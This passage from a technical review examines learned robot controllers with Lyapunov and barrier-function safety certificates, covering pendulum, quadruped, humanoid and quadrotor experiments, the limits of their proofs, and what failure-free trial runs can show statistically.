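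Westenbroek and colleagues replace the ordinary cost ℓ(x, u) of a step with

W(x′) − W(x) + ℓ(x, u).

For example, suppose the system is x′ = 1.2x + u without force limits, with ℓ = x² + u² and γ = 0, so the learner ignores later costs. Under the ordinary cost, the best action is u = 0, because no action can change the present x, and the system drifts away from the goal. Adding the change in W = 2x² to the cost makes the best action u = −0.8x, which gives x′ = 0.4x. From x = 1, W falls by 1.68 and ℓ is 1.64, so the total cost is −0.04.

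If some action makes this total zero or negative at every state, the optimal policy provably stabilizes the system for any discount factor. A cruder W requires a higher discount factor. For instance, a W designed for a strong motor is crude for a pendulum with a weak one, which may have to swing back and forth and temporarily raise W. The condition depends on the robot's true dynamics, which are unknown, so the theorem does not guarantee that the learned controller will stabilize the physical robot.

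The first robot was a cart that had to swing up and balance a 60-centimetre pendulum. A policy trained in simulation with γ = 0.999 failed on the real machine. Westenbroek and colleagues kept that policy and used its value function as W. They trained a second, smaller network on the machine, with γ = 0, to correct the motor voltage by up to 4 volts. After one ten-second episode, the combined controller swung the pendulum up, but the motion near the top was not smooth and the controller failed from some starting states. After a second episode, it swung the pendulum up consistently and recovered from several pushes.

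The A1 is a four-legged robot with 18 degrees of freedom. Its existing controller followed speed commands poorly because its feedback gains were not well tuned. A small network learned to correct the controller's accelerations during 30 ten-second runs, and tracking improved significantly. In a second test, the robot carried an unknown load equal to a third of its own mass. With one minute of data, the error in its body height fell to about a third of its earlier value.

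These are impressively small amounts of data, but the hardware baselines were weak: a poorly tuned controller and a policy trained without data from the real machine. The comparison with an ordinary learning cost took place in simulation, where the quadruped needed about 2,000 steps with the new cost to reach a tracking error that took 24,000 steps with the ordinary one. The robot results are presented as plots and a video, without success rates.

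### A humanoid trained with a barrier function

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner et al., 2025) trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran them on the robot without further learning. During training, a barrier filter corrects unsafe actions, and the reward is lower whenever the filter intervenes. The robot runs without the filter.

In the earlier wall example, with h = 1 − x and α(h) = 2h, the filter reduces a proposed speed of 1 at x = 0.9 to 0.2. The violation lowers the reward by 0.8. The difference between the proposed and filtered actions lowers it by another 0.92, using σ = 0.5 from their navigation task and leaving out the overall weight. The learner therefore gets a higher reward if it proposes 0.2 itself.

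A simulated two-dimensional navigation task shows how much the policies depend on the filter. The table gives the share of 1,000 random layouts in which the simulated robot reached its goal.

| Training | With filter after training | Without filter after training |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

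Without a filter after training, the combined method beat the reward alone by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The difference was clearer when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion, at 91.7% against 87.6%. Keeping the filter gave a success rate of 99.0% in both cases.

The humanoid's policy controls 12 leg joints, but the barriers use much simpler models. For obstacle avoidance, the robot is modeled as a disc that can instantly take any horizontal velocity. For stairs, h is the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the vertical face of the next step.

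Yang and colleagues prove that their continuous-time filter also works in a simulator with short time steps. The barrier function h may fall slightly below zero, by an amount that vanishes as the steps get shorter. The theorem applies to a point whose velocity the filter sets directly. It does not cover the full humanoid or a policy that runs without the filter.

The physical humanoid walked around obstacles even when the velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed wooden-pallet stairs, two types of outdoor stairs and indoor steps 30 centimetres high. On the indoor steps, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when controlled by the policy trained without the barrier terms. The stair training also included a revised reward for lifting the feet, so if the comparison policy lacked it, the barrier may not explain the whole difference. Yang and colleagues describe individual runs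 and give no success rates.

### Quadrotors and work from 2026

Ugurlu, Redder and Kayacan (2025), in *Lyapunov-Inspired Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robot Navigation in Obstacle Environments*, also use their certificate only to shape the reward, which depends on how a Lyapunov function changes over one step. In flights with a real quadrotor, the policy slowed down near obstacles and kept a greater distance from them than the baseline, but took longer to complete its missions. Slowing down helps because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. But a penalty in the reward can't rule out a collision, and the trial is evidence of more cautious flight but doesn't establish a certified safe region.

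Some 2026 designs apply a Lyapunov condition while the robot operates. *Reinforcement Learning Goal-Reaching Control with Guaranteed Lyapunov-Like Stabilizer for Mobile Robots* (2026) adds a stabilizing layer to a policy for wheeled robots, meant to guarantee that they reach their goal. *CALOS* (2026) uses a small quadratic program to correct a quadrotor's torques so that they satisfy both a tilt limit and a Lyapunov condition.

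In tests, the CALOS layer reduced sideways tracking error by 55% to 74% compared with unconstrained PPO. Under large disturbances, the quadrotor still violated its limits for up to three consecutive steps. The paper leaves transfer to physical hardware for future work.

### Between the proof and the robot

Measuring the state, computing an action and sending it to the motors all take time, and a certificate that ignores this delay can be badly wrong. For x′ = 1.2x + u, the policy u = −1.1x gives x′ = 0.1x without delay, so v = x² falls by 99% per step. If each action arrives one step late, the system oscillates, and its swings grow by about 5% per step on average. The gentler policy u = −0.4x reduces v by only 36% per step without delay, but it stays stable when actions arrive one step late.

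A certificate can cover a known delay if the previous action is treated as an extra state variable. For a pendulum with a one-step delay, the extra variable would raise the number of points in the earlier grid calculation from 40,000 to 27 million.

Errors in the estimated state reduce the safety margin, as model errors do. Yang and colleagues argue that these errors make filters hard to use on real robots, and that a policy can instead learn to act safely on noisy observations. That is plausible, but they didn't test a filter on the humanoid. Their navigation test doesn't settle the question either, because its disturbances affected the motion, not the measurements.

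The humanoid could not have used a filter on the stairs without more sensors. It sensed only its own body, so it could not have computed its distance to the next riser. The simulator supplied that distance during training.

Many of the proofs assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, and contact violates this assumption. A toe that just clears the edge of a step keeps moving, while one that passes a millimetre lower stops abruptly. The resulting speeds differ by a fixed amount however close the two starting states are, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists. The grid test in Berkenkamp et al. (2017) therefore can't certify a region that contains such an impact.

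Flexible parts add motion that a rigid model leaves out. A motor may stop 1 centimetre short of a wall while the arm attached to it bends 2 centimetres further and hits the wall. A barrier function that depends only on the motor's position would show no violation. Actuators cause similar problems. The method in *CALOS* requires a control-affine model, but according to the paper, more accurate quadrotor models that include rotor speed or blade flapping are not control-affine.

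The humanoid's simplified barrier model also leaves out braking distance, so the robot can hit an obstacle even when it starts from a state where h is above zero, as in the earlier braking example.

The proof can still be useful if a lower-level controller follows the permitted velocity closely enough. If the velocity error is at most e, a system that starts safe can overshoot the boundary by at most e/α. For e = 0.1 metres per second and α = 2 per second, this is 5 centimetres. For a walking robot, someone would have to show that the velocity error does not exceed e during any foot impact.

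### What a run without failure supports

After n independent runs without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. This limit is 95% after one run and 45% after five. A single successful climb therefore shows that the humanoid can climb the stairs, but provides almost no evidence of how often it would fall.

The formula gives 9.5% for the 30 quadrotor flights, but the flights were not independent because each one tested gains that the algorithm had chosen using the earlier results. The figure is at best a rough guide to how safe the tuning process was on this drone, and it does not measure the reliability of the final controller.

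Showing that one policy is better than another takes far fewer runs than showing that it rarely fails. Suppose one policy climbs the high steps in all of five attempts and another in none of five. If the two were equally good, the first policy would get all five successes by chance in only one of 252 cases. But it could still have a failure rate of 45%.

### Certificates in regular service

All of these trials are research demonstrations, and Kushwaha and Biron describe real-world applications as potential. It is unclear whether any system in regular service has a learned controller with a publicly documented certificate. A manufacturer could use a certificate without publishing it. To be useful to outsiders, the documentation would have to specify the exact version of the policy, the certified region, and the limits on delay, estimation error and disturbances.
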